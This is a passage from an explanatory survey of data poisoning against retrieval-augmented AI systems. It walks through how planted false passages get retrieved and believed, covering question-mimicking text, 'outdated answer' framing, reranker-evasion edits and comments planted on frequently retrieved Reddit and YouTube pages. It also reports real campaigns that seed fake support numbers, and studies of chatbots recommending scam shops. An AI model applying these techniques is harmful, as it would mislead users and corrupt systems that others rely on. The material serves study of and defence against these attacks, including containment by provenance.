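# Data poisoning of external knowledge feeds and its containment by provenance

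## How an outside claim reaches an AI system's answer

Data poisoning of an external knowledge feed is an attack on an AI system through the material it reads. Many AI systems answer questions from sources their operators did not write, such as web pages, shared document repositories and the replies of other companies' software. Anyone who can write to one of those sources can plant a false statement, and the system may then repeat it, store it and draw conclusions from it. One way to limit the damage is containment by provenance, in which the system records where each statement came from. Its operator can then withdraw a bad source's statements, and anything based only on them, without discarding everything else.

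The usual design for such systems is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). On its own, a large language model has only the information it learned in training, which goes out of date and includes nothing about a particular company's suppliers. A RAG system first searches a store for relevant passages, then gives them to the model along with the question. This makes answers more accurate and current, but it also lets an attacker influence them through the store, without touching the model or the user's prompt. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) centres on this risk. *PoisonedRAG* (2025) presented the first such attack on a RAG system's knowledge database.

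A feed is an outside source from which a system regularly takes in content. A claim is one statement, taken from a feed or inferred from other claims, that the system can keep or withdraw as a unit. The knowledge store is whatever the system searches when it answers, whether documents, vectors, graph statements or the saved memories of an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, often using other software).

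### A purchasing assistant with three feeds

Suppose a manufacturer runs an assistant for its purchasing staff. The assistant's feeds are a crawl of the public web, a document repository that a partner company maintains, and an API (an interface through which one program queries another) that reports stock levels. A buyer asks the assistant how to get more of part K.

| Label | Claim | Origin |
|---|---|---|
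| w1 | Plant A has closed | Web (planted) |
| w2 | Vendor B is the approved replacement | Web (planted) |
| p1 | Part K comes only from plant A | Partner repository |
| a1 | Part K is out of stock | Stock API |
| d1 | Part K cannot be ordered | Inferred by the assistant |
| d2 | Use vendor B | Inferred by the assistant |
| d3 | Summary containing d1 and d2 | Saved by the assistant |

An attacker wrote both web claims, and both are false. The partner's claim and the stock reply are genuine. If plant A has closed and nobody else makes part K, then nobody can order it. The stock reply supports the same conclusion even without the web claims. The recommendation of vendor B depends on the attacker's second claim, and the summary mixes it with the first conclusion.

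### From web page to answer

The claim that plant A has closed starts as a sentence on a web page. *Turning data into a knowledge base*, from the Amazon Web Services documentation, describes a typical way to import documents. Connectors fetch them through a web crawler or from shared repositories such as Google Drive, SharePoint and Confluence. A parser extracts the text, and other software splits it into passages, or chunks, converts each chunk into a vector and writes the vector to an index. Because the knowledge base keeps its own copy of the page, the assistant can still find the sentence after the page's owner deletes it, until the operator next synchronises the knowledge base with its source.

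Chunk size determines how much surrounding text is retrieved with a claim. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide to the company's search service for developers, gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with consecutive chunks overlapping by 400. A sentence planted in the middle of a long page therefore usually falls into two chunks and enters the index twice.

The vector is a list of numbers that an embedding model, itself a neural network, assigns to a chunk so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. When the buyer asks a question q, the system converts it into a vector as well and scores each candidate chunk c by the similarity of the two, commonly the cosine of the angle between them:

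s(q, c) = f(q) · f(c) / (‖f(q)‖ ‖f(c)‖)

where f is the embedding model. OpenAI's guide illustrates the effect with a question about when people went to the moon. A sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question and scores 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares several and scores 28%. This is a real advance on matching keywords, but the score measures closeness of meaning and has no term for truth. A page reporting that plant A has closed and a page reporting that it is running at full capacity may both lie close to the buyer's question.

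The retriever keeps the k chunks with the highest scores, the "top k". OpenAI's service returns ten by default and fifty at most. Because the number of chunks is limited, a planted page that resembles the user's query can also displace legitimate evidence before the model receives any text, as *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) describes.

Many production systems check relevance a second time. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a reranker, a model that examines the question q and each passage together, rescores the k candidates and passes on only the best m. Rerankers give higher scores to passages that make sense by themselves and contain an answer, and many older attacks fail at this stage. A plain statement that plant A has closed meets both criteria fairly well. If C* is the set of surviving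 passages and g is the language model, the answer is y = g(q, C*).

By default, OpenAI's file search tool adds up to 20 chunks to the model's context, which is the text the model uses to generate its reply. The context also includes the operator's instructions and the buyer's question. With w1, w2 and p1 now in its context, the model replies that part K is unavailable because plant A has closed, and that the buyer should turn to vendor B.

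The stock reply takes a shorter path. AWS describes knowledge bases that turn a user's question into a database query and read the result immediately, without chunks or vectors, and a call to a stock API works in much the same way. An attacker can still poison content that arrives this way. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains public catalogues of attack techniques, has a separate entry for this route, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, which covers content that an attacker places where an agent's tool will fetch it.

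### From answer to memory

The claim can remain in memory after the conversation ends. AWS's *How it works* describes a memory service for agents that first stores the raw exchange. A background process then extracts facts, preferences and summaries and merges them with earlier records. In later conversations, the agent searches these records by meaning, just as it searches documents. The default prompt for session summaries allows anything "explicitly stated or can be logically inferred" from the conversation, and both d1 and d2 meet that test.

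Some kinds of memory are more exposed than others. The service's default prompt for facts about the user takes them from the user's messages and treats the assistant's replies only as context, so the attacker's claim that plant A has closed is more likely to remain in a session summary than in the list of facts. This protection is weak because the buyer may repeat the claim in a message, for example by writing "since plant A has closed, draft an order to vendor B."

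Consumer products have moved the same way. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announces that the Claude assistant now adds topics to memory during a chat and shares them with Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks. Users can read, edit and delete each entry, so they can correct a false one if they recognise it as false.

The assistant's conclusions d1, d2 and d3 are derived claims, meaning the system produced them from other claims. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) represents a memory store as a graph, with an "influence" edge from one item to another whenever the system used the first as support in producing the second. The edges lead forward from w1 to d1, d2 and d3, and back from d3 to the web, the partner and the stock API.

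Provenance is a record of where a claim came from and which earlier claims went into it. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a short guide from the US research organisation, uses a broader definition from IBM that covers the origins of data and its history through each transformation. The guide notes that tracking typically starts when a system takes the data in. OpenAI's search results still name the file each chunk came from, but the record becomes less complete once an answer is stored in memory. AWS's service can send a notice when a memory record changes. The notice includes the record's identifiers, its namespace, the extraction strategy, the time, the text and an open metadata field, but has no field specifically for the documents behind the text. ChatGPT can show sources beneath an answer that draws on personal context, though OpenAI cautions that they may not include every factor that shaped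 the response.

### Poisoning, training data and planted instructions

Poisoning, in the sense that matters for the purchasing assistant, means planting content in a feed or store so that the system reaches a conclusion the attacker chose. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives a formal version. Let D be the original knowledge base and D_poi a set of documents that the attacker crafted. After the attack the system searches

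D′ = D ∪ D_poi

while the retriever and the model stay as they were. The definition has a cheerful corollary: take D_poi away and D is back. But this holds only as long as the system writes nothing of its own into the store. Once the assistant has saved d3, removing the attacker's pages leaves D plus a summary that those pages helped to produce.

Deleting a document cannot undo the poisoning of training data, because the attacker's examples have already altered the model's parameters. The developer must retrain the model or try to remove the examples' influence by approximate methods. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves the term "data poisoning" for this case, in which the attacker controls some of the training data. It uses "resource control" for the power to alter documents or web pages that a system takes in while running. Developers also gather training data from the open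 web, so one planted page could end up in both a model's training data and a store.

Data poisoning is harder to distinguish from prompt injection. An attacker using prompt injection plants instructions, while a poisoner plants false claims. For example, an instruction on a web page for any AI reading it to ignore the approved supplier list is an injection, while a false statement that vendor B is on the list is poison. Injection works because, as NIST explains, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Poisoning would work even if engineers separated the two perfectly, because the system receives and uses the false statement as data.

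Classifications differ on whether data poisoning includes planted instructions. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists data poisoning separately from attacks that use external data to carry injected instructions. *RAGuard* (2026) limits its defence to "factual corpus poisoning", which excludes injected instructions, floods of irrelevant passages and hidden triggers. NIST, however, classes the poisoning of a knowledge base as indirect prompt injection, and MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* covers both false facts and instructions. Both groupings are defensible. The two attacks can be grouped together because they require the same write access, depend on the planted passage being retrieved, and can appear in a single document. Separating them is more useful for a defender, because a filter that removes commands will miss a false claim such as "vendor B is the approved replacement".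 The distinction can still be small, since that claim is grammatically a statement of fact but works almost as an instruction to a purchasing assistant.

### What the attacker controls

Most research on the subject assumes that the attacker can only add content to sources the system takes in. *DenialRAG* (2026) gives examples of sources that a deployer does not fully control: Wikipedia, indexed web pages, company wikis, shared documentation and imports from third parties. The attacker cannot change the model's parameters, the retriever or the user's question.

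Within those limits, assumptions about the attacker vary. The attacker in *ShieldRAG* (2026) understands the general workflow of retrieval and generation and may add several documents for each target question. *ToxicRAG* (2026) is stricter and allows only one added document per question. Its attacker knows the question in advance but cannot edit or delete genuine documents and does not know which retriever or language model the victim uses. Nie and colleagues also let the attacker modify a limited number of existing documents and, in their main setting, practise on openly available models similar to the victim's.

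Under any of these assumptions, as *ShieldRAG* stresses, an attack succeeds only if the system retrieves the planted text and the model then gives the answer the attacker wants. The chance of success is roughly the product of these two probabilities, and a defender can try to reduce either one. For example, if the system retrieves a passage 90% of the time and the passage then sways the model 80% of the time, the attack succeeds on about 72% of attempts.

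These are assumptions about write access, and the experiments built on them do not establish how often attackers have it. *ToxicRAG* explicitly leaves that question out of its evaluation. In the purchasing example, the attacker controls only some web pages and cannot write directly to the partner's repository, the stock API or the assistant's memory. However, d3, which contains the attacker's recommendation, still ends up in that memory.

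Researchers have studied how to plant such claims far more than how to secure the store against them. Of the 135 studies that Xu and colleagues selected, 42 mainly concern attacks that poison knowledge before retrieval, while only 4 mainly concern defences at that stage, which include store integrity, provenance and repair. A defender has four broad responses along the path from feed to memory. Screening rejects content that looks false or malicious before it enters the store or reaches the model. Outvoting compares several sources or passages, so that a minority of bad ones cannot determine the answer. Storing apart and pruning keeps each source's claims in a separate layer with their provenance, so that the operator can withdraw a bad source's claims, and any claims that depend only on those, without removing the rest of the store. Starting again discards the contaminated store and rebuilds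 it from a state that the operator believes to be clean.

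## How false documents get retrieved and believed

A planted page succeeds only if the retriever selects it and the model then gives the answer it contains. *PoisonedRAG* (USENIX Security 2025) derived both conditions and built an attack to meet them. Later attacks have mostly kept its basic design and changed the wording of the false passage.

### The two conditions

Let q be the target question, r the attacker's answer and p the planted passage. With D′ as the poisoned store and g as the language model, the conditions are

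p ∈ top-k(q, D′) (retrieval)

g(q, {p}) = r (generation)

The generation condition holds if a model gives the attacker's intended answer when the passage is its only context. This is a simplification, because a real context contains other passages, but the attacker cannot see those. *PoisonedRAG* argues that a passage that can produce the answer alone is also more likely to produce it alongside other passages.

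An attack can sometimes work without meeting the second condition in this form. For example, the planted claim about plant A makes part K seem unavailable only when combined with the partner's genuine claim. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, built a test for such cases. The test removes the planted passage from the context, then the genuine passage, then both, and counts a case only if the false answer needs the two together. A defence that examines passages one at a time could easily miss such an attack.

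The two conditions can also conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer, while a persuasive false story may rank too low for the retriever to select it. *PoisonedRAG* therefore splits the passage into two parts. The first closely resembles the question, which gives the passage a high similarity score. The second is a short false account written by a language model, such as an announcement that Tim Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI.

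Tests of each part alone show what it contributes. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with Wikipedia as the store, the question-like part reached the context every time but produced the attacker's answer for only 3% of questions. The false account alone produced it for 69%, because the retriever found only about half of the planted copies. Together they reached 97%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the false account alone succeeded every time because it was already similar enough to the question to be retrieved. An attacker who writes on topic may therefore need no special retrieval text, so a defence that looks for such text could miss the attack.

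The main experiment covered 100 factual questions from each of three datasets. The stores held 2.7 million passages for Natural Questions, 5.2 million for HotpotQA and 8.8 million for MS-MARCO, a collection of Bing queries and web documents. The researchers planted five passages per question, the same number the retriever returned. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across all eight models, which included GPT-4 and several versions of LLaMA-2, the success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. Knowing the retriever's parameters gave an attacker little advantage.

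These figures are striking for five planted passages among millions, but the model's context also held only five passages. On Natural Questions, the attacker's text filled 96% of those places, so the model usually read no genuine passage. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, fairly objects that such a test measures whether a model follows a context the attacker dominates, and reveals little about how it weighs conflicting evidence. *PoisonedRAG* established that a handful of planted texts can displace genuine passages from the context even when the store is very large.

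### One document against genuine sources

An attacker who can plant only one document has to compete with other documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG for this situation. The attack presents the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as the latest information. By Korn's account, its two variants originally scored 95% and 97% on Natural Questions.

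*ToxicRAG*, from September 2026, develops the same idea into a story. In the false document, the attacker acknowledges the old answer, invents events that overturned it and attributes the new answer to several authorities. With one false document per question and five retrieved passages, the attack succeeded on 86–91% of Natural Questions items, 74–80% of HotpotQA items and 61–63% of MS-MARCO items. The tests used four small open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. *PoisonedRAG*'s attack, cut to one document, succeeded only 22–46% of the time in the same tests, even though its document ranked first more often.

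The *ToxicRAG* figures come from searches of small stores rather than the full datasets, which greatly limits what they show about retrieval. The stores held 115 to 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO, plus 100 planted documents each. Planted documents therefore made up nearly half of the Natural Questions store. They also made up nearly half of what the retriever returned from it, including documents aimed at other questions. On MS-MARCO, the retriever found a planted document for only 66% of questions, yet the attack succeeded on more than 60%, so the documents seem to have persuaded the model nearly every time they were retrieved. How often they would be retrieved from a store of millions is unknown, although in a single run on HotpotQA with up to 100,000 genuine documents, *ToxicRAG* was less sensitive to store size than one variant of CorruptRAG.

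A false document is more persuasive when it explains why the correct answer is wrong than when it only asserts a false one. *DenialRAG* offers the most direct evidence. Its planted document names the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. When the researchers removed this denial and left only the false assertion, the attack's average success rate across four models fell from 79.0% to 58.5% on Natural Questions, with similar drops on the other two datasets. A web page reporting that plant A closed last month, and that some directories still list it as open, would likewise discredit the genuine pages before the model weighs them against the false one.

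### What a reranker stops

Text that only echoes the question should score less well with a reranker than with a retriever. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of reranking on 500 questions from each of the three datasets, with five planted documents per question. The retriever fetched 100 candidates, a small reranker kept the five it ranked highest, and Llama 3 8B wrote the answer. The researchers had tuned the reranker on 1,000 examples, none of which contained an attack.

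With the reranker, *PoisonedRAG*'s success rate on Natural Questions fell from 72.6% to 34.8%. The template version of CorruptRAG fell from 85.8% to 3.0%, and a more fluent rewrite of it fell from 85.0% to 27.2%. The reranker also improved accuracy on the unpoisoned store, from 33.4% to 37.4%, so operators who already use one get some protection without giving up accuracy. An ordinary reranker may stop fewer attacks, however, because the researchers also appended the target question to every candidate before reranking, which removed any advantage a planted passage had from containing the question.

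Yang and colleagues then wrote false passages as coherent, focused answers so that a reranker would rank them highly. These succeeded on 63.0% of the Natural Questions items with the reranker in use. Small spelling changes to about 1% of the text, guided by the reranker's scores, raised the figure to 72.2%. With a single planted document, the version with spelling changes succeeded on 58.6% of the Natural Questions items but only 31.6% of those in MS-MARCO. Changes tuned against one publicly available reranker also worked against another, though somewhat less well. For the version without spelling changes, increasing the pool from 40 candidates to 100 reduced success from 76.4% to 63.0%.

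### The same false document in four architectures

The system around the model matters a great deal. Korn tested the same poisoned documents on four system designs, all running GPT-5-mini over 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. The test used 921 items from Natural Questions for which an ordinary search found a genuine passage with the answer in its top ten, so the one document planted per question had to compete with a correct one. Korn tried a plain false passage and a version of the CorruptRAG attack, both supporting the same wrong answer.

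| Architecture | How it reads | Success, plain passage | Success, CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | One search, then one reading of ten passages | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | The model chooses its searches and decides when to stop | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | One agent per passage; the agents argue and an aggregator answers | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | The model writes code to inspect and compare about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

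The percentages cover only questions that the system answered correctly without poison and for which the planted document reached it. An attack succeeds only if the document is both retrieved and believed, so the two rates multiply. The vanilla system retrieved the plain passage about 61.5% of the time and, when it did, gave the false answer 52.1% of the time. The product is 32%, close to the 32.8% measured over all questions.

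In the vanilla system, CorruptRAG almost always reached the context and succeeded on 83.0% of all questions. Korn attributes 18.0 percentage points of CorruptRAG's 50.2-point lead over the plain passage to better retrieval and 32.2 to more persuasive wording. In the agentic system, retrieval accounts for 4.3 points and wording for 30.2. Preventing the attacker from manipulating the search would therefore leave most of the advantage in place.

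The agentic system can search for corroboration, which probably explains why it resists plain falsehoods. But when CorruptRAG succeeded against it, 63% of its wrong answers repeated the attack's language about outdated sources, compared with 34% for the vanilla system. A buyer who received one of these answers would also get a reason to distrust the correct one.

The recursive system's low rate may be due to a better method of comparing passages, or to dilution, with the poison carrying less weight as one passage among 2,600 than as one among ten. The experiment cannot separate these causes. In *DenialRAG*, attack success on two small models stayed between 83% and 93% when the context grew from one passage to twenty, with the planted one always included. This gives some reason to doubt that dilution works at small scales, but twenty passages is far fewer than 2,600. The recursive system is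 also slow, with a median response time of 79.5 seconds, compared with 6.4 for the vanilla system and 11.0 for the agentic one.

The debate result deserves less weight because Korn's reimplementation answered only 56.6% of questions correctly on the clean store, compared with about 92% for the other three. It also may not represent the original design or voting defences in general.

### Why the measured rates differ

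Attack success rate is nominally the fraction of target questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer, but researchers vary in how they define both the numerator and the denominator.

| Study | Planted documents / passages retrieved | Questions counted | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* | 5 / 5 | All | The attacker's answer appears in the reply |
| *ToxicRAG* | 1 / 5 | All | A model judges that the reply adopts the false claim and the clean reply did not |
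| Yang and colleagues | 5 / 100, reranked to 5 | All | The attacker's answer appears in the first sentence |
| *DenialRAG* | 1 / 5 | Those answered correctly when clean | The attacker's answer appears in the reply |
| Korn | 1 / 10 | Those answered correctly when clean | A model judges that the reply gives the false answer and not the correct one |

The choice of questions affects how hard the attack is. In the reranker study, Llama 3 8B answered only a third of Natural Questions items correctly before any attack, so the attacker had no correct answer to displace on the rest. Korn and *DenialRAG* exclude questions the model already gets wrong, so their rates come closer to measuring the harm an attack does to a working system.

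The scoring method matters even more, because text matching counts a reply as a successful attack even if it mentions the false answer only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong scored the same saved replies in two ways, using HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B and one planted passage per question. Text matching counted 60 successes in 100, while a model judging whether each reply endorsed the false answer counted 35 and classed 9 more as uncertain. With one published defence switched on, the counts were 60 and 11. The defence therefore removed about two thirds of the successes by the model's count, but none by text matching.

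*PoisonedRAG* checked its text matching by hand and found much smaller gaps, for example 97% by text matching against 92% by hand for GPT-4. This is probably because its models were given hardly any genuine passages, so they rarely mentioned the false answer in order to dispute it. Text matching is less reliable in more realistic tests, where models are given more genuine passages.

A single rate also hides the errors that a defence causes. Dahal and Xiong propose running every question four times, on the clean and the poisoned store, with and without the defence. If P is the share of questions on which the defence prevents the attacker's answer, and J the share on which it introduces that answer, the net reduction is

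N = P − J

In the HotpotQA test above, text matching gave 20 preventions and 20 introductions, a net reduction of zero. The researchers then read those 40 pairs of replies and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions.

Some of the variation comes from real differences between systems. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 configurations on questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. Raising k, the number of passages retrieved, from 2 to 5 increased the chance of retrieving a planted passage by about 9 percentage points. Attack success was about 7 points lower with retrieval by meaning than with keyword search, and about 14 points lower with retrieval through a graph of linked documents. Adding a second, clean copy of the database cut success by about 4 points, while poisoning both copies added about 6. These are averages, and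 the effects of k and the retriever depended heavily on the dataset. A larger k makes a planted document more likely to enter the context, but it also brings in more genuine passages that can contradict the planted one.

*Confundo* (2026) warns that older attacks can be much less effective than first reported once a system splits its documents into chunks. Pereira and colleagues found little difference between chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, but their planted text was a single paragraph, which probably fits in one chunk at either size. The two findings are compatible because splitting weakens an attack when it separates the text that triggers retrieval from the text that makes the false claim.

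### How newer models fare

Most of these experiments used older or smaller models. *PoisonedRAG* tested models from 2023, and the main results of *ToxicRAG* and the reranker study come from open models with at most 9 billion parameters. Korn tested GPT-5-mini, which dates from 2025. None of the studies tested the strongest models on sale at the end of 2026.

*DenialRAG* tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash, both released in 2026. It compared four cheaper or smaller models with a "frontier" group of those two, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. All five single-document attacks had lower average success rates against the frontier group, but the size of the drop varied. The denial attack's rate fell from 83.5% to 53.2%, and CorruptRAG's fell from 76.5% to 64.7%.

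Nor did each new version improve on the last. The denial attack averaged 52.3% on GPT-4o, 69.3% on GPT-5.2 and 39.7% on GPT-5.5. CorruptRAG did far better on GPT-5.5 than on the older GPT-4o:

| Dataset | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 57% | 91% |
| MS-MARCO | 36% | 69% |

Some of that increase may come from text matching, if GPT-5.5 more often discusses the false answer before rejecting it. The study does not include a second scoring method to check this.

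*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested two other models released in 2026, but with only 15 attack scenarios. The attacks worked in 7 scenarios on GPT-5.3 and 9 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 14 on Llama 4. The difference between GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too small to rank them on so few scenarios. Larger models are not always more resistant. Pereira and colleagues found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b adopted the false answer about 17 percentage points more often than the smaller Llama 4 Scout, partly because it declined to answer less often.

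*DenialRAG* suggests why false claims that something recently changed hold up best against stronger models. A model that learned the correct answer in training can recognise a direct contradiction, but it cannot rule out from memory that the facts have changed since. If a web page falsely reports that plant A closed last week, even a much better model would need another source, or knowledge of who wrote the page, to tell that the report is false.

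## Entry through the open web, shared repositories and external APIs

Laboratory attacks on a corpus usually assume that the attacker can already write to it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, object that this is often unrealistic for private or curated collections. How hard it is to insert a claim depends on the feed. Almost anyone can publish on the open web, only members can add to most shared repositories, and normally only the provider decides what an API returns. There is plenty of evidence for the web and much less for the other two routes.

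### The open web

Anyone can set up a website, comment on a forum or edit a wiki, and some attackers also break into other people's sites. An assistant that searches the web relies on the search engine to rank useful pages highly, and it often cannot tell who wrote a sentence. *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, from the Identity Theft Resource Center, warns of "cloaking", in which a site serves false information to AI crawlers and something else to human visitors, so a person who opens the page to check may not see the text the assistant read.

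A false answer drawn from the web may come from a page written to influence chatbots, from ordinary search spam aimed at people, or from the model's own mistake. All three can cost the user money, but only the first is deliberate poisoning. Reports of chatbots misleading people often fail to distinguish between them.

The clearest deliberate attacks involve fake customer-service numbers. Aurascape (2025), an AI security company, described in December what it believed was the first real campaign of this kind. The attackers placed false airline support numbers on hacked government and university sites, WordPress blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. Gizmodo gives Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews as examples of systems that could present such numbers as authoritative.

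Three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, documented similar activity in September 2026, in a campaign known as Dark Sourcery. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), they detected active attacks on 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. The attackers place thousands of new posts each day on government and academic websites and on social media. They write the phone numbers with emojis and special Unicode characters, which get past filters but remain readable to AI systems. Callers reach a professional-sounding call centre that offers to help with their actual booking or enquiry but charges far more than the official rate, so some victims may never realise they rang the wrong company.

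The figure of 374 is a count of brands under attack. It does not measure how often chatbots gave out a false number, and the companies that could measure this showed little interest. Google told the researchers that misleading AI-generated information was outside the scope of its reward programme for security flaws. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible" because a model's responses vary from one query to the next. This variation makes a single bad answer hard to verify, but a false number that appears in one reply out of twenty can still reach many travellers.

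In other cases the link to AI is weaker. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes scammers who use search spam to promote fake support numbers for payment services, and identifies one AI-generated summary that gave such a number to Apple Pay users. The scammers would have had a reason to post the number even without AI summaries. Android Authority reports that ChatGPT's shopping results included cloned versions of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. Researchers suspect poisoning but have not shown it.

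The role of chatbots in a May 2026 malware campaign is also uncertain. Help Net Security's *AI chatbot recommendations lure users to cryptojacking malware sites* explains that the attackers used the names of applications popular with owners of powerful graphics cards, which are valuable for mining cryptocurrency. Microsoft concluded that chatbots had sent some victims to the download sites. But Expert Insights' *AI Chatbots May Be Directing Users to Cryptojacking Download Sites* notes that this finding rested on correlated data and that Microsoft had not confirmed the mechanism.

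### Bad shops and invented champions

The company Podqi measured how often chatbots show shoppers risky websites, whatever the reason. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy them and whether they had regional websites. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that the sample contained 6,795 answers. The sites that Podqi counted as risky impersonated real retailers, posed as defunct ones or sold knockoffs.

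Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed one, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% showed it without comment and only 9% warned the user. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, about 9% of all answers showed a risky site and about 5% recommended one. Smaller brands fared worse, probably because fewer genuine pages compete with the fake ones.

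These rates are high enough to worry shoppers, but they don't measure poisoning. Counterfeit shops have always had reason to seek high search rankings, and a chatbot that repeats search results will direct users to such a shop even if the shop's owner has never thought about AI.

Models also make mistakes when nobody has planted false information. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, the search-marketing company Ahrefs invented a brand called Xarumei and asked chatbots 56 questions about it. Some questions assumed events that never happened, such as a surge in Black Friday sales. In the first phase, Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions and sometimes confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi, while ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 answered 53 or 54 correctly. A field test of poisoning needs a baseline like this one to distinguish the attacker's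 effect from the model's own mistakes.

In the best-known field test, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website in February 2026. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that the site gets little traffic and that the article cited a recent contest in South Dakota, which he had made up. By the next day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating his claim to be a champion, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Germain writes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that the work took 20 minutes.

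This is good evidence that a page can influence a chatbot without a hacked site or a large audience. It is weaker evidence about questions that other sources also answer, because nobody else had ranked journalists by hot dogs eaten. A false report that plant A has closed, by contrast, might have to compete with the plant's own website and the trade press.

Google has since updated its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. The company says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

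### Short comments on popular pages

Zhang and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the planted text has to compete with genuine sources. They studied deep-research agents, which break a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. An attacker cannot predict those searches, but for many topics they keep returning the same few pages that anyone can add to, such as a Reddit thread about cancelling a Comcast subscription.

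The researchers measure this with a page's recurrence. For a page u and a set Q of related questions, it is

ρ(u; Q) = (number of questions in Q for which the agent retrieves u) / |Q|

where |Q| is the number of questions in the set. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group of product comparisons, which gives that video a recurrence of 1. An attacker needs only to find a page with high recurrence and add a comment to it.

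The main test put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, all running GPT-4o-mini. The researchers used software to intercept the agents' search results rather than posting anything on the live web. Whenever the one page chosen for each topic came up, the software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to its snippet, the short extract shown with a search result.

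| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Named the invented entity in its report | Named it, among runs that retrieved the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

No agent named the entity without retrieving the altered page, so the middle figure is the product of the other two. In one example, Co-STORM described a non-existent restaurant, Sol Azteca, as "highly recommended" based on a single sentence in a snippet from an Austin food forum.

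The attack's success varied widely by topic, though each topic had few questions. When agents retrieved the altered page, they named an invented roadside-assistance service 45–100% of the time but an invented cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time. No agent retrieved an altered page on weight-loss supplements during the test, and two of the three had no recurring page of this kind. The researchers suggest that health authorities and similar sources dominate the search results for that topic.

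A longer page weakened the attack only a little. In a second test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, on three pages per topic. The added text made up 0.5–3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, but the agents still named the invented entity in 30–53% of the runs that retrieved it. A model can evidently repeat a small false passage even when most of the retrieved text is genuine.

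The researchers also drew 460 questions from online communities that discuss supplements, most of them not approved by the US drug regulator. With one altered snippet, Co-STORM recommended a non-existent compound in 46 of its reports, or 10%. The rate was lower than in the main test mainly because the questions were more varied, so the agent retrieved the altered page for only 99 of them. Even at this lower rate, someone may act on a single recommendation to take the compound.

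These experiments used a small model from 2024, and the researchers did not measure how long a planted comment would survive moderation. *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit* (Antipov, 2026) reports Reddit's response that it has long fought spam, bots and coordinated campaigns and may ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to prove they are human. But after a draft of the study became public, moderators of several communities said they were already dealing with posts meant to manipulate AI answers. Their reports are evidence of real attempts, though not of how many succeeded.

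The researchers also did not attack commercial agents, since that would have meant posting false content on the live web. They did count how often the agents cited user-generated pages, which made up 12.1% of the 5,157 sources cited by Gemini Deep Research but only three of the 748 cited by OpenAI Deep Research. These figures understate exposure because an agent can read a page without citing it. The gap between the two agents suggests that developers can limit this risk considerably through their choice of sources.

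### Shared and federated repositories

Members of a shared repository add material that all of them can search. The repository may be a partner's document library, an industry database, a public knowledge graph or a wiki. Possible attackers include a dishonest member, anyone who steals a member's password and, on an open wiki, the general public. Systems that use the repository tend to be built on the assumption that each member has checked its own contributions.

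One member's content can reach the others in two main ways. In a pooled repository, members upload documents to a single index, and a false document competes for a place in every member's results from then on. In a federated repository, each member keeps its own index. A coordinator sends a question q to all n members, each returns a list of passages L_i(q), and the coordinator merges the lists and keeps the best k:

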